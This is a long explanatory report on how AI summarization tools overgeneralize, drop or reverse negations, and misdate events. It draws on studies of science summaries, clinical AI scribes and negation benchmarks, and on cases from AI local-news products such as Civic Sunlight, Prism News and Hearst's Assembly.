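The figure of 4.85 also combines models that behaved very differently. The study's regression results imply odds ratios, relative to the human summaries, of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. This comparison included no version of Claude. An odds ratio also doesn't show how serious the changes were, since omitting dulaglutide's dose counts the same as changing a single verb.

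### Asking for accuracy, and lowering the temperature

When the study's prompt included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing", the odds of a generalized claim were 1.9 times those with the plain prompt, although the plausible range was wide, from 1.1 to 3.3. For the six models tested with both prompts on the medical abstracts, generalized summaries rose from 315 in 600 (53%) to 386 in 600 (64%). DeepSeek alone accounts for more than half of that increase, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Another prompt, with instructions to "take a deep breath" and work step by step, made no significant difference overall.

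Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who think of a pink elephant more when they try not to, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation is that the instruction prohibits inaccuracies but doesn't mention limits. "Dulaglutide is effective" doesn't look inaccurate unless someone has asked for the dose and the length of the trial. The plain prompt also scored best for short summaries of council meetings, so there is little support for adding a general request for accuracy.

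Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token, had a larger effect. The model gives every possible next token a score z, and the token's probability of being picked is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. A low T concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and at T = 0 the software in effect always picks the top one.

The odds of a generalized claim were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. If half of the summaries were generalized at 0.7, about 19% would be at 0. Many chat products don't let users change the temperature, so a newsroom would usually need to use the model through its programming interface (API). A low temperature also won't help if the model's most likely wording is the generalized one.

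### Is the original wording the right standard?

Matt Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that the study sets too strict a standard. Abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, and the discussion sections of the same papers routinely go further. Readers expect a summary to explain what the results mean, which takes some generalizing. In his view, the study measures how closely models keep to a text's wording and can't separate exaggeration from reasonable inference.

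The study's data partly support this. Subtracting the medical abstracts from the full set leaves 100 general-science abstracts, 88 of which contained a generalized claim, compared with 20 of the medical ones. In GPT-4 Turbo's summaries with the plain prompt, the count rose from 20 to 50 for the medical abstracts but only from 88 to 91 for the others. Leading medical journals commonly prefer the past tense, so some of the "overgeneralizations" may be changes from one journal's house style to another's. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) also found large differences between fields in how strongly abstracts state their claims.

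But the experts at *Journal Watch* also had to make research short and readable, and their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that these writers may be more careful than, for example, a university press office. The caution of abstracts can't be the whole explanation either, because when models summarized full articles, the odds of a generalized claim were 6.7 times as high in the summaries as in the articles.

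They also accept that a broad claim can be justified, and say that they used the original as a baseline without judging it. They argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get the original's claims at their original strength. This is a good standard for accountability reporting. A reporter can draw a wider conclusion from an audit, but has to know whether a conclusion in the summary came from the auditor or the model.

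### Does a change of tense mislead anyone?

Tense is a harder question, and the headline counts depend on it. Chin-Yee told Utrecht University that changing "was effective in this study" to "is effective" can make results seem more widely applicable than they are. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues then tested how readers respond to such wording. They showed 432 people research conclusions in three versions: a present-tense generic, the past tense, and a hedged form with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to everyone. The researchers also collected 100 sets of ratings from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

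Past-tense conclusions scored about a third of a point lower than generics for how broadly they apply, on an average that includes the chatbots' ratings, so tense seems to have a modest effect on how far readers think a finding applies. The effect was larger for psychologists than for people without advanced degrees, who are closer to a newspaper's audience. An earlier experiment with laypeople, by Clelland and Haigh, found no such difference between past-tense conclusions and generics. Past-tense claims also scored very slightly higher for credibility, so a reporter who keeps the original past tense probably won't seem less credible to readers.

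The same experiment may help explain why models write this way. When asked to choose the best wording for a typical finding, only 6% of people chose the bare generic, while ChatGPT-5 chose it in 52% of its responses. Most people preferred "this study suggests".

### Current models

Grawitch also tried the study's three prompts on the study's own text, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the shifts did not reliably appear. As Grawitch says, this is an anecdote, but it is a reason not to apply the 2025 percentages to newer models. There seems to be no full replication on 2026 models.

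*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) is the closest test, but it examined research reports that AI systems wrote from many sources, which is harder than summarizing one text. For each main conclusion, a model searched the cited documents for evidence that supported it and for evidence that limited or contradicted it. GPT-5 then scored the conclusion from 1 to 5 by the smallest repair that would make it faithful. A score of 2 meant the conclusion needed a caveat, and 3 or more meant the claim itself had to change.

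On the largest set of questions, 29% of the conclusions from OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude's good results in the 2025 study are therefore a poor basis for choosing a model now. The exact ranking is uncertain because, in a check on 73 conclusions, GPT-5 scored Luna, another OpenAI model, more leniently than a human scorer did. It was harsher than the human on the two other systems in the check, neither of which was Claude.

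The researchers then tried to reduce the problem. The figures below are the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

| What the model worked from | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search, with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents, with instructions | 12% | 25% |

These instructions were much more specific than "do not introduce any inaccuracies". The model had to state the conditions in which a result was shown and not generalize beyond them. It also had to point out disagreements between documents, avoid combining separate findings into a stronger one, and say when the documents did not support a conclusion. Full documents mattered because the models had rarely read their sources in full. With web search, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 fetched the full text of 2%. A reporter who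 uploads a record already supplies the document, if the product passes all of it to the model.

### An auditor's finding

No study seems to have counted the three shifts in government audits. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) covers legal texts, but it tests whether models accept faulty summaries of Korean court judgments. In one case, the model Qwen3.5-9B accepted a summary that gave the right outcome but left out the Supreme Court's rebuttal of the lower court. Applying the research on science summaries to audits is therefore an inference. This finding is invented:

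> Auditors tested 40 overtime payments from March and found that 14 lacked a supervisor's approval. The department introduced electronic approvals in June, which this audit did not examine.

A model could broaden it in three ways:

- **The limited claim becomes general.** "The department's overtime payments lack a supervisor's approval." The 26 approved payments disappear, and a story could accuse every supervisor of failing to check.
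- **The past becomes the present.** "About a third of the department's overtime payments lack a supervisor's approval." The proportion is right for the March sample, but the June change may have solved the problem.
- **The description becomes advice.** "The department should require a supervisor's approval for all overtime." A reporter could easily write that the auditor had called for this, when the audit recommended nothing.

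Audits probably resemble medical abstracts more than other government records do. Both report findings from a particular sample and period, usually in the past tense, and a summary can drop any of those limits. Minutes mostly record events, so a model is probably less likely to turn "the board voted" into a general statement about boards.

Tense may also matter more in an audit than in a trial report. A drug that worked last year will probably work this year, but a department may have fixed its approvals since the auditors visited. The science summaries rarely added new advice, but a false recommendation in an audit story would attribute to a public official something the official never said.

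A reporter summarizing an audit with AI could adapt the instructions Singha Roy and colleagues used, asking the model to give the sample and period for every finding, keep the original tense, and list only the auditor's own recommendations. This wording is untested on audits, so the reporter would still have to check the summary against the audit for missing caveats.

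## Lost and reversed negations in clinical notes and benchmarks

A negation error reverses a claim, rather than overstating it as a dropped caveat does. No one seems to have counted negation errors in summaries of government records. The best count of such errors comes from medicine, where products called AI scribes turn recorded consultations into doctors' notes. This is much like summarizing a council meeting, since the model has to reduce a rambling conversation to a short text that other people will act on.

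In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 450 of these notes sentence by sentence. Most of the transcripts came from mock primary care consultations. The researchers ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, changing the prompt or the sequence of steps between experiments. Clinicians wrote the notes in one experiment for comparison, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the rest.

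Two doctors compared each note with its transcript. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant and the note left it out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
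|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Errors found | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Errors rated major | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The doctors classed 82 of the 191 hallucinations as fabrications, 56 as negations, which contradicted what the doctor or patient had said, 33 as mixed-up topics and 20 as invented causes. The researchers considered negations, about three in ten of the total, the most worrying type. Most negations appeared in the plan, the part of the note that sets out what should happen next.

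The researchers conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm. That is true of a single error, but there were nine times as many omissions, so major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. The omission rate of 3.45% also looks lower than it should, because it is a share of a total that includes greetings and small talk that no note would include.

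An omission can remove a negation too. In one consultation the patient said "No allergies at all", and the note didn't record it. The doctors rated this omission as major, since a colleague reading the note could not tell whether the patient had no allergies or nobody had asked. Council records contain many negative statements like this one. If a summary leaves out "The city received no other bids", the winning company will seem to have beaten competitors when it had none.

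### False denials

AI models can drop a negation or add a false one. In its classification of medical hallucinations, *CuraView* (2026) gives the example of "no history of diabetes" becoming "history of diabetes", which it describes as a small change to the text that can alter the whole assessment of a patient's risk. But in several of the errors that researchers have found in actual notes, the model writes a "no" where the record has a "yes".

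One patient in the GPT-4 experiments reported tiredness and feeling hot, but the note read "No other significant symptoms." *One note in three* (2026) counts errors by three AI scribes already in use. Of its 618 verified findings, 16 are false denials of swelling or redness. In one case, a patient reported inflamed knees and the doctor found them red and swollen, but the note recorded no redness or swelling. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a test on simulated medication histories, the scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, including a prawn allergy that it recorded as no known allergies.

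Medical notes routinely list symptoms a patient doesn't have, so a model may wrongly add a "no" because that wording is so common. None of the three studies tests that explanation. If it is right, summaries of council minutes carry a similar risk, because minutes are full of stock negatives such as "no public comment" and "no conflicts declared". A reporter should therefore be as suspicious of a "no" in the summary as of one that is missing. For example, "No residents objected" is hard to verify without reading the full record of a long hearing.

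*One note in three* also includes ten findings in which a warning lost its urgency. A doctor told one patient to get in touch urgently in case of sudden weight gain. Every phrase in the note was genuine, but it attached the weight gain to the instruction for booking a routine appointment. A summary of a contract could similarly mix up two deadlines, one that triggers a fine and one that triggers a reminder letter.

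### From sentences to summaries

As with wrong facts in the council summaries, a small error rate per sentence adds up over a whole summary. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one hallucination in 30 sentences, about the length of the average note in the study, is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36%. For negation errors alone, the rate is 56 in 12,999, or 0.43% per sentence, which gives about a 12% chance of at least one in a 30-sentence summary.

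Errors probably aren't independent, though. One of the 18 experiments produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. In that experiment, the model first broke the transcript into a list of short facts and then wrote the note from the list. If every experiment had about the same number of sentences, the error rate was around 7.5% in that one and 1.1% in the rest. A 30-sentence summary written with the list method would then have about a 90% chance of containing at least one hallucination, compared with about 29% otherwise.

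Errors can also cluster within a summary. If the model misreads which motion the board voted on, every later sentence about the result may be wrong. If hallucinations always came in pairs, the same overall rate would mean that only about 20% of summaries contained any, but each of those would have at least two. So 36% may be too high, and a reporter who finds one error has good reason to look for others nearby.

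The failure of the list method is a warning, because asking for the facts first seems careful. The model writes the final text from its own list, so a "not" left out of the list is also missing from the final text. The experiment used an old model, and a newer one might do better.

Another experiment did much better, with no major omissions and three hallucinations in 25 notes, affecting at most 12% of them. The prompt told the model to fill in a fixed set of fields, include all important negations, preserve quantities and avoid generalizing terms. An early version of this approach had produced 61 major omissions but only four hallucinations, so the revisions mainly reduced omissions. The researchers changed several instructions along the way, so it's unclear how much the line about negations helped. A reporter could still easily add a similar line asking for every motion that failed, every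 condition, and everything the record says did not happen.

All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company whose product writes such notes, so they had an interest in showing that careful prompting makes it safe. They report that the clinicians' own notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the AI's.

Newer models still lose small but important words. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replaced a term in a radiology report and checked whether a plain-language summary reflected the change. When the term expressed confidence, GPT-5-mini's summaries missed the change 22% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5's missed it 20% of the time. For names of diseases and abnormalities, the figures were 8% and 12%. Both models missed changes involving the word "suspicious"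 more than half the time, although there were only 46 such cases. Confidence terms are qualifiers, not negations, and writing for patients may encourage a model to drop them. But "not" is also a short word that modifies something more conspicuous, so the result is at least a reason for caution about negations.

### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Most research on language models and negation uses short questions instead of summaries. For the largest recent test, reported in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built 105,048 pairs of prompts that differ by a single negation. A pair might be "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any other city is a correct answer to the second. They counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one.

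The eight models tested repeated their answers in 37% to 71% of cases, including 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. These are current or very recent commercial models, so the problem has persisted beyond the systems of 2023 and 2024.

Some of the repetition may come from how unusual the questions are. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the more common question. That would be reasonable in conversation, but it could lead a model to misread a contract.

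The researchers then looked for the cause inside four of the smaller models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 12B. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's, and neurons, which can raise or lower the scores of possible next words. The researchers copied internal values between the runs with the original and negated questions, in both directions, to see which values changed the answer.

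In Gemma, "not" first affects how the model processes the words that define the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". The effect then reaches the end of the prompt, where the model forms its reply. Some attention heads that normally look up "Madrid" pay less attention to "Spain", while others pay more attention to "the capital of", so the answer is still a city. Finally, certain neurons raise the score of an alternative such as "Paris", and they tend to raise the same few alternatives whatever the original answer was.

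When the model repeats its answer, all of this still happens, but too weakly. For one attention head, the share of attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated its answer. The model also repeated its answer more often when it was more confident in that answer originally. People, by contrast, are thought to recall the original fact and use it to decide what to rule out, so that knowing the capital of Spain makes it easier to name a city that isn't the capital.

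Weak suppression only partly explains these failures, however. The researchers took cases where the model had repeated itself and artificially strengthened the changes. Removing what the selected heads contributed from words like "Spain" changed the answer in only 5% of these cases. Doubling the effect of the selected neurons changed it in 41%, and doing both changed it in 42%, so most of the failures remained. Promoting an alternative seems to matter more than suppressing the original.

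### Training a model to change its answer

Yoon and colleagues propose a form of extra training that amplifies the shift the model already makes. For each possible first token of the answer, they compare its score after the original question with its score after the negated one, and set a target:

target score = original score + β × (negated score − original score)

At β = 1 the target is what the model already does with the negated question. The researchers increase β until some alternative beats the original answer by a required margin, which is larger when the model was more confident to begin with.

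Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 after the original question, a lead of 4. After the negated question, "Madrid" drops to 8 and "Paris" rises to 7, so the model still outputs "Madrid". If the required margin is half the original lead, "Paris" must lead by 2. At β = 2, the target for "Madrid" is 10 + 2 × (8 − 10) = 6, and for "Paris" it is 6 + 2 × (7 − 6) = 8, a lead of exactly 2. The researchers train the model towards these targets and penalize changes to its answers to ordinary questions.

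Training Gemma on one of the six sets of questions raised the share of cases in which it changed its answer from 58% to 97% on that set, and from 47% to 85% on the other five. Its average score on general tests barely moved. Simpler training methods also made the model change its answer, but they had side effects. One made it give the same few replies to almost everything, and two others often produced the wrong kind of reply, such as something other than a city when the question called for a city.

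Newsrooms can't apply this method to a commercial chatbot, because it requires access to the model's internal weights. Developers could, but the method rewards a model for moving away from an answer, and no one has tested whether it would also help a model keep a "not" when it rewrites a sentence.

A competing explanation of the failures is that models may register a negation but still prefer the wrong answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models sentences to complete, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared the scores of a right and a wrong ending. The models preferred the right ending for 92% to 97% of the positive sentences but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, where chance is 50%. Yet adding the "not" shifted their preferences in the right direction at least 95% of the time.

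Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to attention heads in the later layers, which follow simple associations and override correct earlier processing. Disabling attention in those layers raised accuracy on negated sentences to between 64% and 69%. Yoon and colleagues think the problem is a weak correction, not a separate shortcut. Both could be true, and the difference hardly matters to a reporter, because in both accounts the model processes the "not" but something stronger outweighs it.

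### Answering a question and carrying over a "not"

These figures don't measure the share of negations that a summary gets wrong. A model summarizing the vote on Harlan's contract can copy the words "not to renew" from its context window. It doesn't have to override a well-learned answer and produce another, as it does when asked what is not the capital of Spain.

The clinical notes suggest that carrying over a negation is far easier, since only 0.43% of their sentences had a negation error. Most sentences may have offered no chance to make one, but even if only one in ten did, the error rate for those would be about 4%, still far below 37%, although GPT-4 was a much older model than Luna or Sonnet 5. The false denials are also a poor match for what the benchmark tests, because a model that writes "no swelling" about a swollen knee hasn't ignored a "not" in the record.

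Giving a model the facts doesn't fully prevent these errors, though. Two of the six sets in Yoon and colleagues' test supply documents about invented people, so the models can't answer from memory. The table shows how often the two commercial models repeated their answers.

| Questions about | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real people and places, from memory (PopQA) | 45% | 34% |
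| Fictional families, with documents (PhantomWiki) | 61% | 33% |
| A fictional world, with documents (SynthWorlds) | 68% | 65% |

Models did no better when the answer was in a document than when they had to remember it, and often did worse. The questions still require an alternative, and summaries don't, so the percentages don't apply to summaries, but the idea that a strong expectation can outweigh a "not" may well apply. Boards renew most contracts and councils approve most permits, so errors in summaries would tend towards approval. If that is right, models are most likely to get the rare refusals wrong, and those are often the votes worth a story. This would be easy to test by taking real minutes, changing "approved" to "denied" in half of them, and checking how many of the summaries change too.

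A third task is judging whether a finished sentence is true to its source, which matters because newsrooms may use a second model to check the first. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) started with statements that other researchers had labeled as true or hallucinated. They had GPT-4o insert one "not" into each, so that true statements became false and false ones true. After filtering, they had 1,950 pairs of original and negated statements, including 400 pairs of summaries.

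Four small models then judged both versions. On the summaries, adding "not" reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 66% to 52% and Mistral 7B's from 60% to 51%. Random guessing would have scored 50%. Across the summaries, dialogues and question-answer pairs, the four models were much more likely to call a statement hallucinated when it contained a "not", and the number of faithful statements they correctly recognized fell by 75%. Neither showing the models examples nor asking them to reason step by step consistently improved the results.

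A small model used as a checker might therefore flag a correct sentence, such as "The board voted not to renew", as an error, and a hurried editor might wrongly change it. Seo and colleagues did not test large commercial models, so their result applies mainly to the small, free models that a newsroom might run on its own computers to keep documents private.

### Reversed health advice

In 2025, BBC journalists reviewed how AI assistants handled questions about the news and found a negation error in an answer from Google's Gemini. The answer was that Britain's National Health Service recommends that smokers who want to quit "should use other methods" than vaping. The service does recommend vaping to these smokers, Press Gazette reported. The false half of Gemini's sentence contains no "not", so its wording gives no sign of the reversal. According to Nieman Lab, 51% of the answers in the study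 had significant issues, and 19% introduced factual errors.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) then had 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) reports at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and major accuracy issues in 20%. However, the chatbots were answering news questions, which is a different task from summarizing a record that a reporter has supplied.

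### Wordings to watch for

Some phrases in public records are easier to reverse than a plain "not". The examples below are invented.

| Wording | Record | Reversed summary | What the record means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double negative | "The auditor did not find that the payments were unauthorized." | "The auditor found that the payments were unauthorized." | The auditor made no such finding, but may not have cleared the payments either. |
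| "Unless" | "The city will not issue the permit unless the owner removes the tank." | "The city will not issue the permit if the owner removes the tank." | The owner has to remove the tank to get the permit. |
| "Failed to" | "The department failed to reject three late bids." | "The department rejected three late bids." | The department let the late bids stand. |
| Motion to deny | "The motion to deny the rezoning passed, 5–0." | "The rezoning passed, 5–0." | The council refused the rezoning. |
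| Appeal | "The board denied the neighbors' appeal against the permit." | "The board denied the permit." | The owner keeps the permit. |

Of the phrases in the table, only "failed to" has some direct evidence behind it. Seo and colleagues added a small share of indirect negations to their test, including "fails to", "hardly" and "unlikely that", and the models still did worse on negated text. The table includes the other phrases because each makes the reader combine two elements that can reverse a meaning, such as "not" and "unauthorized", or a vote in favor and a motion against, and losing or misplacing either one changes the meaning.

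The false summaries about the rezoning and the neighbors' appeal report a real vote but misstate what was voted on. The record had no "not" for them to drop, so a reporter who searches it for negative words should include "deny", "reject", "appeal" and "repeal" as well as "not" and "unless".

A failed motion to deny is harder still. If the council had voted 3–4 on the motion to deny the rezoning, both "The rezoning failed, 3–4" and "The council approved the rezoning" would be wrong. The members would only have declined to refuse it, and the developer might still need another vote. Calling that an approval would be a status error, like reporting "approved" for something a board only discussed. A summary of any vote should include the wording of the motion, since "failed, 3–4" is much better news for the developer if the motion was to deny than if it was to approve.

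## Automated newsletters about town meetings

Civic Sunlight, a startup in coastal Maine, misstated the status of two projects in its free newsletter for Concord, New Hampshire, on 12 November 2024. It told subscribers that the council "has approved funding" for Memorial Field and the Penacook Library Activity Center. The council had only discussed the field, which still had no funding. The library also came up, but it had been funded years earlier and had recently opened, according to the Concord Monitor's *You can get a local news-ish product built entirely by A.I* (2024). Catherine McLaughlin, who covered the meeting for the Monitor, said the software had made something up because it lacked the context to summarize either topic.

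Tom Cochran and David Mortlock started the company because they had no time to watch their own town's government meetings, which were online. At first they put a transcript straight into ChatGPT, which Cochran said produced "incredible amounts of errors and hallucinations". By the end of 2024 they were collecting transcripts from municipal websites and running them through a series of eight language models, for about $25 a meeting. By May 2025 the newsletters covered some twenty towns and had more than a thousand subscribers, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *The Rise of AI Local News* (2025). The newsletters consist of short summaries by topic, with links to the relevant moments in the video, and no person writes any of the text.

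### From the recording to the newsletter

Civic Sunlight's errors entered at different steps. One newsletter misspelled Megunticook Lake, near where the founders live, as "Megunticock Lake", which amused readers. The table shows how that name and the claim about Memorial Field passed through the process.

| Step | The lake | Memorial Field |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A speaker says "Megunticook". | The council discusses the field. |
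| Transcript | The software mishears the name as "Megunticock". | The discussion probably comes through intact. |
| Summary | The model copies the wrong name. | The model turns the discussion into an approval. |
| Newsletter | Readers laugh. | Readers learn of a decision that the council never made. |

The middle steps for Memorial Field are inferred, but some evidence supports them. *City Council Pushes for Urgent Repairs to Memorial Field* (2024), a summary of what seems to be the same meeting by another AI product, Citizen Portal, describes a "detailed discussion" of the field and a running track that could become unusable within two years. So the recording was probably clear enough for software to detect that the council was still talking.

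A reporter who searched the transcript for a vote on Memorial Field would find none and could correct the newsletter. But a search for the lake would only turn up the same wrong name, so the reporter would need the recording, a map or someone who lives nearby to catch that error.

The library claim is harder to check than the other two. The council had probably approved money for the center at some point, so "has approved funding" may be literally true, and a speaker at the meeting may have said so. The claim misleads because it appears in a newsletter about that week's meeting, which makes the approval look new. A checker would need earlier minutes or a reporter's memory to discover that the funding was old. Open Council Network, which also summarizes council meetings, warns its readers that a meeting may discuss earlier decisions without making a new one.

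Running the text through eight models may remove some errors, but each model can also add new ones. Cochran compared the arrangement to cooking with different ingredients, which doesn't make clear whether the later models still receive the transcript. If they receive only an earlier model's draft, they can't check a word like "approved" against the transcript. GPT-4 had a similar problem with clinical notes, making far more errors when it wrote them from its own list of facts.

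A summary seems to have misreported a decision about Memorial Field in the same way again in March 2026. The opening paragraph of tldrgov's *City Council* (2026), a short digest of a Concord meeting, reports that the council approved money for improvements to the field and for new vehicles. The digest's list of decisions shows the field's bleacher project and two dump trucks as "tabled", or postponed, until a public hearing on 13 April. A reader could spot this conflict without consulting the record, but only by reading past the first paragraph.

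### What 90 to 95% accuracy means

Cochran told the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) that Civic Sunlight's model is typically about 90 to 95% accurate. This is the founder's own estimate, with no published method, and its meaning depends on what Cochran was counting. If 90 to 95% of claims are correct, a newsletter with 20 claims would contain one or two errors on average. If 90 to 95% of newsletters have no errors, only one in every 10 to 20 would contain a mistake. Neither measure covers omissions. ChatGPT-4o got less than 1% of facts wrong in CJR's test on council transcripts, so getting 5 to 10% of claims wrong would be a poor result, although the two figures may rest on different standards.

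Cochran accepted that even 5% was a problem for a product that goes directly to the public. In the fall of 2024, the founders partnered with the Midcoast Villager, a newspaper that combines four older Maine outlets. The Villager's reporters can search all of Civic Sunlight's summaries, including those for towns without a public newsletter, such as the island of North Haven. Alex Seitz-Wald, the paper's deputy manager, said reporters could get a summary "and then dive further" into a meeting.

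This protects the Villager's readers, because the summaries now go through a reporter before they become stories. It does much less for Concord subscribers to the free newsletter, which still had no human writer in May 2025. The Concord Monitor said it would never publish the output of software that hallucinated so much, though its parent company was considering using AI to keep track of towns its reporters can't cover.

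Errors also cost money that the $25 doesn't include. Kal McKay, who takes minutes in Canterbury, New Hampshire, made this point in *AI in local news*, a column about the Concord newsletter (McKay, 2025). McKay estimates that each resident who contacts a town office about a false report takes up about 20 minutes of staff time. At that rate, fifteen calls about Memorial Field would take five hours of staff time, which taxpayers would pay for.

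### Old events in Gallup

Prism News, a four-person Israeli startup, ran more than 200 AI-written local news and hobby sites in the United States, and no one edited individual articles before publication. One site covered McKinley County, New Mexico, whose main city is Gallup. The city's daily newspaper, the Gallup Independent, closed in February 2026 after more than a century.

That July, heavy monsoon rain flooded Gallup. Prism published a story about a woman drowning in floods, and residents thought it was about the current ones. She had died the year before, and the new floods had killed nobody, as Source New Mexico reported in *As Gallup officials respond to recent flooding, they say an AI news* (Lohmann, 2026). City officials used part of a meeting about the floods and a broken water main to decide how to warn the public about Prism.

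Another Prism story, on 18 July, described two women being robbed and beaten at a Walmart. Further down, the article gave the date of the robbery as 3 March 2020. The story still drew about 250 shares and dozens of comments, most of them from people worried about safety at the store. As with tldrgov's digest, the correct information appeared below a misleading opening.

Prism also misdated a council action. In a story about a proposed data center, it correctly reported that Gallup's council had deferred action, but gave the date as 29 April 2026. Straight Arrow News' *When AI reports the news, facts don't always get in the way* says the local weekly, the Gallup Sun, had reported that the vote took place a day earlier. *Gallup City Council punts decision on wastewater agreement*, by Bowling and Lohmann, also gives 28 April, and reports that the council voted 4–1 to delay its decision. The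 council voted at night, and software could easily mistake the date of a news report for the date of the vote, though nobody has shown that this happened. A one-day error hardly matters for a postponement, but it could matter a great deal for a decision that sets the deadline for an appeal.

Zachary Metzger, who directs Northwestern University's research on the state of local news, told Straight Arrow News that errors like these are predictable where software has few sources. It ends up using material from a year or several years ago without accounting for its age. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Source New Mexico that Prism's Gallup stories appeared to come largely from Facebook posts. Elsewhere the company mostly reworked other outlets' journalism. Prism was therefore often summarizing secondhand material, and readers had no link to a recording or minutes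 to check the stories against.

Prism warned in its AI disclosure that "dates can be misordered, and context can be missed", according to *Michigan's newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others' reporting* (Howard, 2026). Howard, a reporter at Interlochen Public Radio, also found that Prism had given the wrong reason for a recall petition against a county prosecutor in Michigan. Much of the checking fell to the newsrooms whose work Prism was rewriting, and the company corrected several Michigan stories after the station contacted it. Spin Class' *The Tiny Israeli Start-Up Behind Hundreds of AI Pink Slime News Sites* reports that in one case Prism had published the name of an underage abuse victim, which the station had withheld. A Prism executive told Spin Class that the company corrects mistakes when it becomes aware of them, but would not explain how it learns of them.

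By 17 August 2026, Prism had emptied its site and announced that it had "completed our initial experiment", according to *Prism News shuts down network of more than 200 AI-generated local news sites* (Howard, 2026). Similar sites are still running. In November, one of them, London News North, published a story about a school in Enfield becoming apartments for seniors. The story seems to have come from a Connecticut newspaper and to be about the Enfield in that state, not the one in north London, according to *A group of AI-generated local news websites is confusing British and American* (Tameez, 2026).

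### Hearst's Assembly

Hearst Newspapers, which owns the San Francisco Chronicle and the Houston Chronicle, built a tool called Assembly that sends its meeting summaries to reporters. More than 200 programs check government websites every hour for new recordings. Assembly extracts the audio and transcribes it with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Tim O'Rourke, who runs the Hearst team that developed the tool, explains in *Hearst's new tool harnesses AI to expand local news coverage of public meetings* that it then puts the transcript in a spreadsheet where every timestamp links to that moment in the meeting.

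The *San Francisco Chronicle*'s tool, Assembly, emails reporters when a meeting transcript contains one of their keywords. Reporters can also ask OpenAI's GPT-4o for a summary, or ask it what a particular member said. In ISOJ's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), the transcript of a journalism conference panel, O'Rourke describes a summary that condensed a three-hour, roughly 16,000-word public works meeting in San Francisco into about 11 items. A reporter who knew the city's bureaucracy noticed one that would have meant nothing to O'Rourke, and turned it into a story about public spending. Other stories that began with Assembly include one about hospital delays that kept patients waiting in ambulances, according to the Online News Association's *San Francisco Chronicle*, an account of an award the paper won for the tool.

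In training sessions, Hearst tells reporters to check the source material before publishing anything from a meeting, and shows them how to follow a summary's timestamps to the recording. This check would have caught the Memorial Field error, because a reporter who played the discussion would have heard no vote. It would not catch omissions, because a missing item has no timestamp to follow. O'Rourke told an interviewer in Storybench's *From Slack Bots to Story Tools* that Assembly lets journalists "skip the hours-long recordings", but a reporter who skips the rest of the meeting won't hear what the summary left out.

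The keyword alerts help with this because they search the whole transcript rather than the summary, but they can miss names that the transcript misspells. A reporter with an alert for "Megunticook" would have received nothing about "Megunticock Lake", so it helps to add alerts for likely mishearings of important names.

Hearst has published figures on how much its newsrooms use Assembly but apparently no error rate. Between May 2024 and April 2025, the tool transcribed 13,119 hours of meetings, and journalists requested more than 1,500 summaries. If the average meeting lasted three hours, the tool transcribed about 4,400 meetings, so most probably never had a summary. Reporters who follow their training must have found some errors, and a log of those errors would be a good start on an error rate.

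Hearst has since released a public version, Meeting Monitor, for Houston Chronicle readers. O'Rourke said in News Machines' *Hearst Dev Hub AI Tools That Work* that his team had to adjust the models and the presentation because readers and journalists have different needs. Readers also haven't had the training Hearst's staff received, so an error rate would be more useful to them.

### When AI drafts the official minutes

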